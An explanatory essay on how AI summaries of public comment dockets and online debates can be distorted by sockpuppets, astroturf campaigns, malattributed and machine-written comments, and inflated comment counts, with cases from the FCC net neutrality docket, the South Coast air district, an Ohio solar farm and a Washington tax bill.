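# How an AI Should Summarize or Close a Public Discussion That May Be Flooded by Sockpuppets

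## The task and the three places where it arises

Public bodies and online communities often invite anyone to comment on a question. A popular question can bring in more text than anyone has time to read, and people now give that text to AI assistants and ask what it shows. Some of the writers may not exist, because one person can write under a dozen names or use a language model to produce any number of differently worded comments. An organisation can also recruit supporters to comment and conceal its own role. The assistant then has to describe the discussion without knowing how many people took part.

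Suppose a reporter uploads several thousand comments on a proposed government rule and asks, "What does the public want?" The assistant could list the reasons the commenters gave, estimate how many people hold each view, or announce that the public has rejected the rule. Most readers would accept any of these as an answer, and the three are easy to confuse.

A published example from July 2026 does this. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed to rewrite the rules for federal grants, and roughly 51,000 comments were online by July 9. In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) used a language model to label every comment by its position, its concerns and the kind of person or organisation behind it. They listed the objections, mainly political control over grant decisions and the sidelining of scientific peer review.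 They put opposition at about 94% and support at 6%, and called the response a "categorical 'no'".

### A docket, a wiki debate and a deliberation platform

A docket is the public file of a proposed rule, including the comments on it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the US law that governs rulemaking, an agency publishes its proposal, takes written comments from anyone for a set period, and explains its reasons when it issues the final rule. Courts also expect the agency to answer any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Most proposed rules attract little notice, but a few attract a lot. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments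 across 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, the website that more than 200 US agencies use. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, and a small number of very large dockets drove the growth.

Nobody checks who these commenters are. *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered ten agencies that receive many comments. All ten accepted anonymous comments in practice, and even a required name field could be filled with a single letter. The current Regulations.gov form, as described in OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, lets the sender choose between individual, organisation and anonymous, and then requires a reCAPTCHA test. The test is meant to stop software from filing comments, but it doesn't verify that a human sender has given a true name. The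 agency makes the decision, and Marcum and Paine point out that the statute does not require it to consider the number of comments.

Other governments run similar exercises. The European Commission's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act drew 4,325 responses between July and October 2025, about 94% of them short entries typed into a web form. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a language-model system that sorts these responses and traces them back to their sources.

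The wiki or forum debate is smaller and more argumentative. On Wikipedia, editors who disagree over whether an article should exist publicly post their views and reasons. After about a week a closer, normally an editor who took no part, reads the thread and writes a statement of what the participants decided, weighing their arguments against the site's policies rather than just counting votes. Almost anyone can join under a username without giving a real name, although a few trusted volunteers can look up the network addresses behind accounts they suspect. The closer's statement takes effect unless somebody successfully challenges it. This makes the wiki an awkward place for an assistant, because its summary would be the decision, whereas an agency that receives a poor summary of its docket still has to decide for itself.

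On a deliberation platform, people mostly vote. In Polis, an open-source program best known from Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations, participants write short statements and mark other people's as agree, disagree or pass. They do not reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support in more than one group. A person or a language model may then write up the result. The organiser decides who takes part and how strictly to check their identities, which can range from an open link with almost no checks to an invited sample with verified names. Whoever commissioned the exercise usually decides what to do with the results. Researchers have begun to test the written summaries, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares 18 language models as summarisers of public opinion.

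### Sockpuppets, Sybil attacks and astroturf

A sockpuppet is an account that pretends to be a separate person but belongs to someone already taking part in the discussion. The word comes from the hand puppet. In American politics it could also mean a person controlled by someone else, and by the 1990s people on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, were using it for false identities. The practice is older than the internet, since Walt Whitman reviewed his own books anonymously. More recently, *The New Republic* suspended Lee Siegel after he posted comments on his own blog as "Sprezzatura", calling Siegel brave, brilliant and wittier than Jon Stewart.

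Computer scientists studied the same trick as a problem of system design. In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence over a system by creating many identities that it controls. The name refers to a 1973 book about a woman whose psychiatrist diagnosed multiple personalities. In the standard paper on the attack, published in 2002, John Douceur argued that a system with no central authority to vouch for identities cannot, under realistic conditions, keep such an attacker out. The two terms overlap, but "sockpuppet" describes an account and "Sybil attack" describes the use of many such accounts together. In the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 net neutrality docket, a single submitter filed over seven million comments under false identities, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022).

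Astroturfing is a different deception, in which a paid or organised campaign poses as a spontaneous one. The term is a pun on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and is usually traced to Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas, who in 1985 dismissed a flood of letters promoting the insurance industry's interests as AstroTurf rather than grass roots. Everyone in an astroturf campaign may be real and may write only once, but the deception is about who started it. In an ordinary mass comment campaign, by contrast, a group openly asks its supporters to write in, often giving them a text to copy. ACUS said explicitly that it does not regard such campaigns as a problem in themselves.

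Text alone is a poor guide to whether anyone organised a set of comments. Marcum and Haddad described the opposition to the OMB rule as "overwhelmingly grassroots rather than orchestrated" because form letters made up only about 16% of all comments. Yet they also report that the American Physical Society and the American Geophysical Union mobilised their members and gave them custom platforms to help with the writing. This was not astroturfing, since the societies acted in the open, but a test for near-identical wording would miss individual letters that members wrote using those platforms.

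### Three jobs inside one question

An AI may be asked to list the arguments, estimate how many people hold each view, or declare an outcome. These tasks need different evidence, and fake accounts distort each one differently.

Sockpuppets do fairly little damage to a list of arguments. A repeated point doesn't change a list of distinct points, and a new, sound point improves it. For example, an error in an agency's cost estimate is worth listing whoever finds it. Sockpuppets do more damage when a claim rests on the speaker's own experience. If a commenter claims to be a nurse whose clinic closed after a similar rule, the comment's value depends on whether the commenter really is a nurse, and ACUS singles out this kind of comment as one where false attribution can deceive an agency. The owner of a "strawman" sockpuppet poses as a stupid or bigoted supporter of the other side, so an assistant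 that faithfully records what the account wrote will make that side's case look worse than it is.

Estimates of support are much more fragile, because every extra account changes the count. For example, if seven people want to keep a wiki article and five want to delete it, one of the five can vote from three extra accounts and raise apparent support for deletion from 5 in 12 (42%) to 8 in 15 (53%) without changing anyone's opinion. On a deliberation platform, the extra accounts can do further damage, because the software also uses the votes to work out which groups exist.

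In the OMB docket, about 2,500 of the roughly 2,900 supportive comments came from one form-letter campaign. If a different person sent each letter, supporters were about 6% of commenters. If one person sent all 2,500, the figure would drop below 1%. Marcum and Haddad do not allege this, and opponents would be an overwhelming majority of commenters either way. But the letters alone cannot show how many people sent them, so the estimate of support could be off by a factor of about seven.

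An estimate also needs a defined population. People choose whether to comment on a rule, so even a docket free of false names would reflect the views of commenters, not the public. The 94% figure was also based on 51,000 comments, less than a third of the number that OMB had posted by October.

Whether false accounts change an outcome depends partly on how close the debate is. Three extra accounts on the losing side of a 40-to-5 debate don't change the result, but in the twelve-person debate they reverse it if the closer goes by the count. A closer who goes by the arguments may still reach the right result, unless a point seems stronger coming from eight apparent people than it did from five. Suspicion also does harm. Losers who believe the other side cheated have less reason to accept the result, and a closer hunting for sockpuppets may exclude a real newcomer for arriving late and agreeing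 with someone.

Government offices already differ in which of these jobs they give to AI. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. Adding up these labels produces an estimate of support. According to the National Law Review, a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is piloting AI to summarise comments and draft replies, a use that stays closer to the arguments. One person quoted by Erickson (2026), in slides on AI in science and management, uses the software only as an index to find where to look: "I don't use AI to read the letters and tell me what's in them."

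### What the assistant can see

An assistant that works from a public docket has the text of the comments, usually some dates, and perhaps names. The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, never releases a commenter's email address, street address or telephone number, and lets each agency choose whether to release the name, city and organisation. According to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *How We Handle Your Comments*, a bulk download of comments sent to the agency contains only the text and some personal details that the sender supplied.

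The fields missing from the public file are the ones that would help show who wrote each comment. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), GAO asked people whose email addresses appeared on comments whether they had sent them. Depending on the agency, between 5% and 30% said they had not. An assistant could not repeat that survey from the public file, and even GAO could reach only part of the record, because most comments at eight of the ten agencies carried no email address. Server logs, which record the network address and time of each visit to a website, would also help. But GAO found in 2019 that nobody had ever linked the Regulations.gov logs to particular comments, so here the agencies had little advantage over an outsider.

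The comment total shown on a docket can also be unreliable. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the count of comments received. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tested this on a land-management docket, and its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. McKenzie (2026) had reported "nearly half a million comments" on OMB's grants docket, and the July analysis of that docket had stated that over 200,000 comments were still waiting for publication. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, established from archived copies of the site that GSA removed the question on September 4. GSA did not change the old totals, and the OMB docket still showed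 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted.

A gap like that can also be innocent. The EPA often posts one representative letter in place of thousands of identical ones. For its recent rule on protected waters, it reported 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. An assistant that counted the downloaded documents would miss nearly everyone who signed a form letter.

An assistant with web access can see more on Wikipedia, where each account's past edits are public, but the IP addresses behind registered accounts are not. A deliberation platform may release its table of votes but keep its login records private. Many users paste a block of comments into a chat window. Names and times may be lost in copying, and the assistant cannot know which comments the user left out.

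## False identities, organised campaigns and machine-written comments

People call a comment "fake" when the person named on it never sent it, when a lobby group arranged it, or when a chatbot wrote it. Only the first always involves a lie, so an assistant that tells a reporter a docket is "full of fakes" has said very little. It would do better to ask separately about each comment's identity (is the sender who they say they are?), organisation (did someone organise it?) and authorship (did a machine write it?).

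A comment is malattributed if the person named on it doesn't exist or didn't agree to it. If a campaign files a letter for a woman who agreed to it, the comment is hers, even if she typed none of it. An anonymous comment names no one, so it can't be malattributed, but nobody can check who sent it.

A comment is organised if somebody prompted it, supplied its wording or paid for the effort. Astroturf differs from an ordinary mass comment campaign because its organiser hides this involvement.

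Whether a comment is machine-written depends only on who or what wrote its text. If a person writes a paragraph and a program submits it ten thousand times, the comments are not machine-written.

### Four hard cases

The answers vary independently, as four cases show.

| Comment | Is the sender who they say? | Did someone organise it? | Did a machine write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real person signs a form letter | Yes | Yes | No |
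| A real person uses a chatbot to write in a second language | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone handwrites a letter under a stolen name | No | No | No |
| A campaign sends a thousand differently worded machine-written letters, each with the signer's consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Repeated wording in form letters is evidence of organisation, but it has no bearing on whether the people who signed are real. A conservation group with 5,000 willing members can honestly produce 5,000 identical letters, even though form letters are the comments that look most suspicious in a spreadsheet.

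A shopkeeper who speaks little English might tell a chatbot in Vietnamese what a proposed rule would do to her shop, then sign the English letter it writes. A language model wrote every word, but the name, opinion and experience are hers. If an assistant gave the letter less weight because it sounded like a chatbot, it would be penalizing her for needing help with English.

The handwritten letter is the only fraud among the four, yet it would pass any check for machine text or copied wording.

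The thousand consenting signers are the hardest case. An estimate of support can fairly count them as a thousand people, since each one exists and agreed. But because the letters all differ, they look as if each signer had thought about the rule and written their own. A signer who read and approved the finished letter has adopted its reasons, while one who ticked a box marked "I oppose this rule" and never saw the letter has adopted only the position. If the model invented a grandson with asthma to make the letter more persuasive, the comment contains false testimony even though its sender is real.

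In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated, according to an extract in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). No detector of AI text is perfect, but even a perfect one would reject the comments from the shopkeeper and the thousand consenting signers while accepting the letter with the stolen name.

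There is still a decent argument for caring about authorship. California state senator Christopher Cabaldon has introduced a bill, SB 1159, that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Cabaldon argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that commenting has always taken some effort, which officials read as a sign of how much people care. If AI removes the effort, officials lose that sign. This seems right, but one-click form letters had already removed most of the effort before chatbots arrived. The argument is also only about how strongly people feel, and gives no reason to think they don't exist.

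### The FCC's net neutrality docket

The biggest known flood of false comments came in a 2017 proceeding of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, and involved no chatbots. The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules that year, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them more for faster service. The proceeding drew more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

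About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repeal and, according to Law & Crime, used the names and personal information of real people without their knowledge or consent. Broadband companies had secretly funded a campaign to generate comments, which hired lead generators, firms that normally collect the contact details of possible customers. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) puts their fees at more than $4 million in total. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and disgorgement, as Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported.

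Most of the other fake comments came from one person on the opposite side. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, a college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments in support of keeping the rules.

Both sets of comments used false identities, but only the industry's came from an organised campaign. A hidden sponsor paid for that campaign, so its comments were astroturf as well as forgeries. The Attorney General found that the companies hid their role, while the contractors they paid forged the names. The student acted alone under a great many false identities, which is a plain Sybil attack. As for authorship, ChatGPT was still five years away, and sending millions of comments required only ordinary software.

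Checking only one side for fraud can also distort the tally. There were 8.5 million false comments for repeal and roughly 9 million against it. An investigator who looked only for industry fraud would have removed the 8.5 million and left the student's 7.7 million in the count. Some four million comments, less than a fifth of the total, were not fake, but even the complete finding does not show which way they leaned, so the question of support remains open.

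### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. An item before the board usually gets a handful of comments, but this one got more than 20,000 opposing emails, and the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The press has tended to conflate three questions about the emails that have different answers: whether the senders' identities were false, whether a campaign organised the emails, and whether a machine wrote them.

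The *Los Angeles Times* used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Its investigation also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

Nobody disputes that someone organised the emails. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign in a sponsored magazine article after the vote. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the same magazine that the company had approached more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, it got at most one message for every 25 people it approached. Klink did not answer when the newspaper asked who had paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas. That connection is a good reason to ask who paid, but it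 doesn't show that Sempra did.

There is little evidence about whether AI wrote the comments. The reprinted story has "AI-Generated" in its headline, but according to its text, it is not clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick has advertised itself as an AI-powered platform, and it sells a tool that helps people write individual letters. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that Clevinger has since denied using such tools in this campaign. Clevinger has an interest in denying it, and a Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura he was "highly skeptical". But the case against the denial is based on what the company offers its clients in general. Outsiders don't know how the comments were written, and an assistant that based its summary on the headline would get this wrong.

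To check identities, the district's staff wrote to 172 people whose names were on the emails (Planning Magazine rounds this to 175) and asked whether they had sent them. Five replied. Two said they had, and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

Three of the five replies pointed to a false email, but that 60% rate is too weak a basis for estimating that 12,000 of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five were a random draw from all the emails, the 95% confidence interval for the false share would run from about 15% to about 95%. They were not a random draw, because 167 of the 172 people contacted never answered. If all 167 had sent their emails, the false share among those contacted was 3 in 172, or under 2%. If none of them had, it was 170 in 172, or about 99%. The lack of a reply doesn't show whether an email was false, since an invented person can't reply, a real one who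 clicked a button may not bother, and anyone might take an unexpected message from an air-quality agency for spam.

Writing to more people in the same way would not have helped much. If the district had picked its 172 names at random and all of them had answered, it would have known the share of false emails to within about eight percentage points, which is close enough to say whether most of the emails were genuine.

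The replies indicate that at least some of the emails were genuine. At least some were also false, unless all three people who denied sending one had forgotten doing so. The district's spokesperson said the replies did not allow "a definitive conclusion regarding the authenticity of the entire batch".

Staff had other grounds for suspicion. Several emails came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The shared address is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a platform that sends messages for its users may well send them all from one account, whether or not the users agreed. The district told Planning Magazine that comments are hard to verify when a hired firm submits them on behalf of individuals. The misdirected thanks suggest that nobody read the text carefully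 before it was sent, but that could also happen with a letter whose signer had agreed to it.

The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in an article that was effectively an advertisement that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". But the board also faced other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and a US attorney had warned the board of a legal challenge if it tried to ban or penalise gas appliances.

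The same pattern has turned up elsewhere. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that the Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to send emails to the San Francisco Bay Area's regional air board. Ten people named as senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had sent nothing. When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to CiviClick emails in favour of a gas pipeline, the supposed senders said they had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

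### A solar farm in Ohio

The false comments in Ohio were few enough for people to check one by one. Open Road Renewables wanted to build Crossroads Solar, a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County, and needed a permit from the Ohio Power Siting Board. Before the hearing in January 2026, Doug Herling, one of the company's vice presidents, went through the public comments and found at least 34 in which the writer had apparently given a false name or falsely claimed to live in the county. All 34 opposed the project, including one that read, "REAL PEOPLE THAT LIVE HERE DO NOT WANT THE SOLAR SCAM!"

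Herling had an obvious interest in the result, so the second check is stronger evidence. For Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026), the reporter looked up all 34 names in a voter-records site and an online directory. Only one was listed in the stated town, and a message to that person's email address bounced. The reporter also found seven newer comments that looked false. A real person can be missing from both sources, such as a lodger who has never registered to vote, but it is hard to believe that this explains 33 of the 34 names.

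That settles the question of identity about as well as public records can. It is still unclear whether the comments were organised, because nobody has shown who sent them or whether they came from one person or several. They may not be sockpuppets in the strict sense, which requires the owner to be already taking part in the discussion. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a machine wrote them.

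Herling removed the apparently false comments, the anonymous ones and repeat comments from the same people, and testified that more than 78% of the remaining commenters supported the project. Removing repeats from a headcount is fair, but removing anonymous comments is harder to justify, because someone who withholds a name has not lied and may simply want to avoid a dispute with neighbours. Dozens of anonymous comments opposed the project, so the 78% is partly a result of removing them. Support was also lower among local commenters, at just above 58% in Morrow County and 44% in the three townships that would host the panels. Herling did not hide this, and testified that opinion was "clearly mixed". The opponents had claimed that residents were against the project by ten to one, but that figure did not hold up under cross-examination.

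The board refused the permit in March 2026. According to Kowalski, in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*, it acknowledged the suspect comments but held that opposition was substantial without them. It relied heavily on resolutions from the county and all three townships, the last of which had opposed the project in December by a vote of 2 to 1. Even someone who thinks this is a poor way to decide about a solar farm can accept the board's narrower point that forty-odd suspect comments do not cancel a township's vote. Whether inflated claims about local feeling had helped to win those votes is a harder question, and Herling argued that they had.

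False names have also been used on the other side of Ohio's energy politics. In 2023 a Cleveland reporter found that dozens of people named on comments in favour of fracking in state parks had never sent them, according to the campaigners Becker, Grim and colleagues (2024) in *Ohio Oil and Gas Land Management Commission must remove deceptive letters*. Those people could complain once somebody told them, but nobody can complain of being impersonated when the commenter is an invented resident of Cardington, Ohio. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Ohio's regulators had still done little about stolen or invented names.

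### Washington's duplicate names

The figure of roughly 37,000 suspect submissions on a Washington State tax bill needs more correction than any other in these episodes. The bill, SB 6346, would tax income above $1 million at 9.9%. Before a committee hearing, anyone can sign in "pro" or "con" on the legislature's website, with or without written testimony, and the site keeps a tally. By late February 2026, more than 100,000 people had apparently signed in against the bill in the House, and fewer than 10,000 in favour.

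On February 23, supporters of the tax said someone had been padding the list of opponents. State senator Victoria Hunt, who co-sponsored the bill, and a former Democratic congressman both found their own names on it. A union official learned that his name had been signed in as "con" at 4:32 one morning, when he was asleep. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that the campaign group behind the complaint said it had confirmed more than 100 such cases. The newspaper also found no sign that the form checked anyone's details.

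These were clear cases of false attribution. The larger number counts repeated names, which are not proven forgeries. *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations*, a press release from Invest in Washington Now, reports 15,573 duplicates for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing, or 37,824 in total. A supporter of the tax did the counting, and the total is questionable because one person could appear in both lists. The next day, the chair of the House Finance Committee further blurred the distinction between duplicates and forgeries. In *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), a statement published by Washington House Democrats, she spoke of potentially tens of thousands of instances of "fraudulent or duplicate data".

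Names can repeat for ordinary reasons. Unmitigated Risk's *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, a blog post about the sign-ins, points out that the form did not confirm submissions, so people who weren't sure it had worked would send it again. It also estimates that Washington has about 800 people called John Smith. This may explain names that occur two or three times, but the press release said that some appeared 50 or even 100 times. The roughly 110,000 opposing sign-ins equal 1.4% of the state's 7.8 million people, and 1.4% of 800 John Smiths is about 11. The very high counts therefore need another explanation, such as a frustrated person pressing the button repeatedly, a prankster or a script.

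Unlike the press release, a companion post, Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), examined both sides. Using 123,289 downloaded sign-in records, it found oddities in each. About 2,800 of the names against the bill appeared only at night. Of the sign-ins in favour, 934 arrived between 1 and 6 a.m. on February 20, all under different names, most of which never appeared during the day.

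The author thinks that burst came from a prepared list of names, and it is certainly strange, but one of the supporting arguments is weak. The author predicted that about 86% of the night-time names would also appear in the daytime records, but only 13.6% did. Most people sign in only once, however, so real people who signed in at night would be mostly absent from the daytime records too. The opposing side's night-time names also overlapped far less than the method predicted, at 21% to 25%, which suggests that the prediction was wrong for both sides.

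The comparison between the two sides is more certain, because it is close to plain arithmetic, and nothing in the allegations comes close to reversing it. Removing the names that appeared only at night leaves about 90,400 opponents and 9,100 supporters. Removing instead every name that appears more than once leaves about 91,000 and 9,000. Even if all 22,251 House duplicates were false and were subtracted from the opposing side, about 88,000 opposing sign-ins would remain against about 10,000 in support.

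That still doesn't prove that 90,000 real people opposed the bill. The post calls a participant "legitimate" if the name appeared at least once in the daytime, and anyone with a long list of invented names could meet that standard by entering each one during the day. The confirmed impersonations don't show the true rate of forgery either. They came to light because politicians and union leaders, or people around them, noticed familiar names on the wrong side, and nobody was looking out for the names of ordinary voters.

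The ten-to-one ratio among sign-ins also doesn't show that Washingtonians were split ten to one. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) calls the sign-ins a better guide to how well interest groups can organise their members. House Republicans had openly used Facebook to urge people to sign in against the bill. That doesn't show who entered Hunt's name, and the House clerk's office was investigating the false and duplicate entries.

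In March, *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) described the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The earlier accounts, from February, don't support that. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that the tax's supporters suspected automated sign-in tools because repeated names arrived seconds apart. A tool that fills in a name and ticks "con" doesn't write a comment, so for most of these entries there is little reason to ask whether AI wrote them.

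### A total that one person could raise

A docket can also mislead when every comment in it is genuine. The old Regulations.gov form included a question about how many people a file represented, since a group might upload a petition with thousands of signatures as a single file. But nobody checked the answer, so one person writing under their real name could add almost a million to the total.

After GSA removed the question, Marcum and Haddad looked for other dockets that it might have affected. They took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025 and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. For most rules the two were close. The strangest exception was a maintenance order for one model of Airbus Canada aircraft, whose docket showed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Such orders usually attract a few comments from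 airlines and mechanics. A Copyright Office rule about how to pay royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad say they can't prove that anyone inflated these totals, but they can't think of another explanation. Any inflation may not have been malicious, since a careless entry in the box would have had the same effect.

A large gap can also be innocent. Some comments may still be waiting for review, an agency may decide not to publish others, and some agencies let one letter stand for thousands, as the EPA did on its protected-waters rule. In that docket, 47 of the posted records are labelled "mass comment campaign", which may explain the gap of nearly 120,000. If those 47 letters account for the whole gap, each one stands for about 2,500 others.

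An assistant therefore can't always trust one of the two numbers. On the EPA's docket, the posted figure would leave out nearly everyone who joined a campaign. On the aircraft docket, the received figure would give a false impression that a city's worth of people had commented. The assistant should report both figures, say what each one counts, and look for representative letters before calling the gap suspicious. GSA took a small step in this direction on September 10, when it relabeled the counter to say that the figure includes unpublished submissions.

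On OMB's grants docket, which still shows the old total, the two numbers differ by 331,952. Marcum and Haddad treat the lower one, 164,654, as the true count, and it is the safer one to quote. But it counts posted submissions, and one submission may carry many signatures, while one person may send several submissions. The difference may include petition signatures that a group declared honestly, letters that OMB never posted, and numbers that somebody made up. Nobody can tell from the public page how much each of these contributed.

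## When the number of comments should count

Even if we knew that exactly 164,654 real people had each sent one comment to the OMB grants docket, it still wouldn't be clear what OMB or a reporter should do with that number. That depends on what the comments contribute, and one comment can contribute several things at once.

### Arguments, testimony and preferences

A comment on a factory's permit might read: "The factory floods my street every spring. Your runoff estimate leaves out the new car park. Don't renew the permit." The sentence about the car park is an argument. Anyone who has the estimate can check whether the car park is missing, and the answer is the same whether a hydrologist or a chatbot wrote the comment. The sentence about flooding is testimony, because a reader who hasn't seen the street has to rely on someone who has. The last sentence states a preference, which matters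 only because somebody holds it.

If the writer of a comment turns out to be invented, any argument in it is as strong as before. Any testimony is worth no more than a rumour, though it might still be a reason to send an inspector. There is no preference to count, because nobody holds it.

If 5,000 real people sign the same form letter, they make one argument, which the agency needs to answer only once. They also express 5,000 preferences, provided that each signer agreed to the letter. Using someone else's wording doesn't change this, and *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, points out that well-funded companies also pay professionals to draft their comments. But if the letter describes flooding on "my street", that can't be true of 5,000 people spread over six states. Most of them have signed their names to one person's experience, so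 an assistant should report one account of flooding, plus whatever signers added from their own lives.

Some comments are harder to sort. If an engineer writes "in my professional judgement the dam is unsafe", that is testimony, even though it looks like an argument, because readers have to trust her training until she shows the calculation. A letter from a union with 50,000 members gives the union's position, but it doesn't represent 50,000 preferences unless the union asked its members, and even then some of them presumably disagreed.

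In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act entitles interested persons to submit "written data, views, or arguments", and "views" covers preferences. People disagree about what an agency should do when it receives a large number of comments expressing preferences.

### The argument that a docket is not a vote

A common reply to any large comment total is that rulemaking isn't a vote. As a legal argument, it runs roughly like this:

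1. An agency must consider the relevant material in the comments and answer the significant points.
2. The law does not require the agency to give weight to how many people made a point.
3. Copies of a comment, sincere or false, add no new point.
4. So a flood of copies leaves the agency's duties as they were.

The first two premises are sound as a general account of the Administrative Procedure Act. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit of rulemaking at the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), notes that under the Act agencies must consider all relevant matters in the comments but need not change a rule in response to each one. IRS officials told the auditors that their legal obligations stay the same however many comments arrive. But a particular statute could require an agency to consider public support, and then the number of comments would matter legally as well.

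The third premise is true of form letters but not of comments written by a language model, which can add to an agency's legal work. The IRS officials observed that AI writes a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point, and said they must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI produced them. If an agency gets ten thousand paraphrases of one objection, someone has to establish that they are paraphrases. If the model also raised forty new objections, six of them significant, the agency must answer those six too.

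It isn't clear how often this happens. The IRS gave GAO two examples of large dockets. A rule on digital asset transactions drew 44,821 posted comments, and one on a tax credit for clean hydrogen drew 29,989. Some commenters on the first rule said they had used AI, and interest groups had supplied templates for comments on the second. Officials said neither set of comments substantially changed the timetable, because they had enough staff at the time.

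Even if all the premises hold, they establish only what the agency must do. The stronger conclusion people often draw, that a flood changes nothing and the numbers are irrelevant, follows only if agencies and everyone else who reads a docket do no more than the law requires, which is plainly false. An agency is free to notice that thousands of people object, and according to the Regulatory Review essay, it can't legally refuse to consider comments that express only views. The essay calls the plebiscite point a "red herring" because nobody argues that agencies should adopt whatever most commenters want. That seems right, since the number of comments can be relevant without deciding the outcome.

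### Who reacts to the count

Reporters and politicians react to comment totals whether or not the totals carry legal weight. The doubtful half-million figure for the OMB docket made news, and people inside the Los Angeles air agency thought the 20,000 emails had influenced its board. Marcum and Paine, who used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, accept that a high total can serve as a "social barometer" of support for a rule. They add that it may hide how few of the comments contain anything a policymaker could use to improve the rule. So an assistant that repeats a false total can do harm even if the agency's lawyers would have ignored that total.

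The political scientist Steven Balla and several co-authors have studied mass comment campaigns at the EPA, which labels them in its dockets. In *Where's the Spam?* (2019), they examined who had organised more than a thousand campaigns on EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2016, and found that both environmental groups and regulated industries had sponsored them. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), Balla, Beck, Meehan and Prasad examined the agency's responses and found little sign that campaigns got what they asked for in the final rules.

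These results fit the legal argument, but they support it less than it may look. A campaign typically asks for something big, such as the withdrawal of a rule, while a trade association's lawyers may ask for a new definition in one subsection. An agency will grant the small request more often, whoever makes it and however many people sign. The studies also cover only one fairly technical agency during five years of one presidency. Comparing requests with final rules misses cases where the agency softened its proposal in advance because it expected a campaign. The results also provide little evidence about elected boards or legislatures, whose members have more reason to worry about angry constituents.

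### When a preference is evidence

Sometimes a decision-maker needs to know how many people object. In the 1980s, the US Supreme Court reviewed the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. Justice Rehnquist's partial dissent touched on public resistance to ignition interlocks, devices that stop a car from starting until the driver has buckled up. If drivers hate a safety device enough to disable it, it will save fewer lives, so their dislike is part of the evidence on whether the rule will work.

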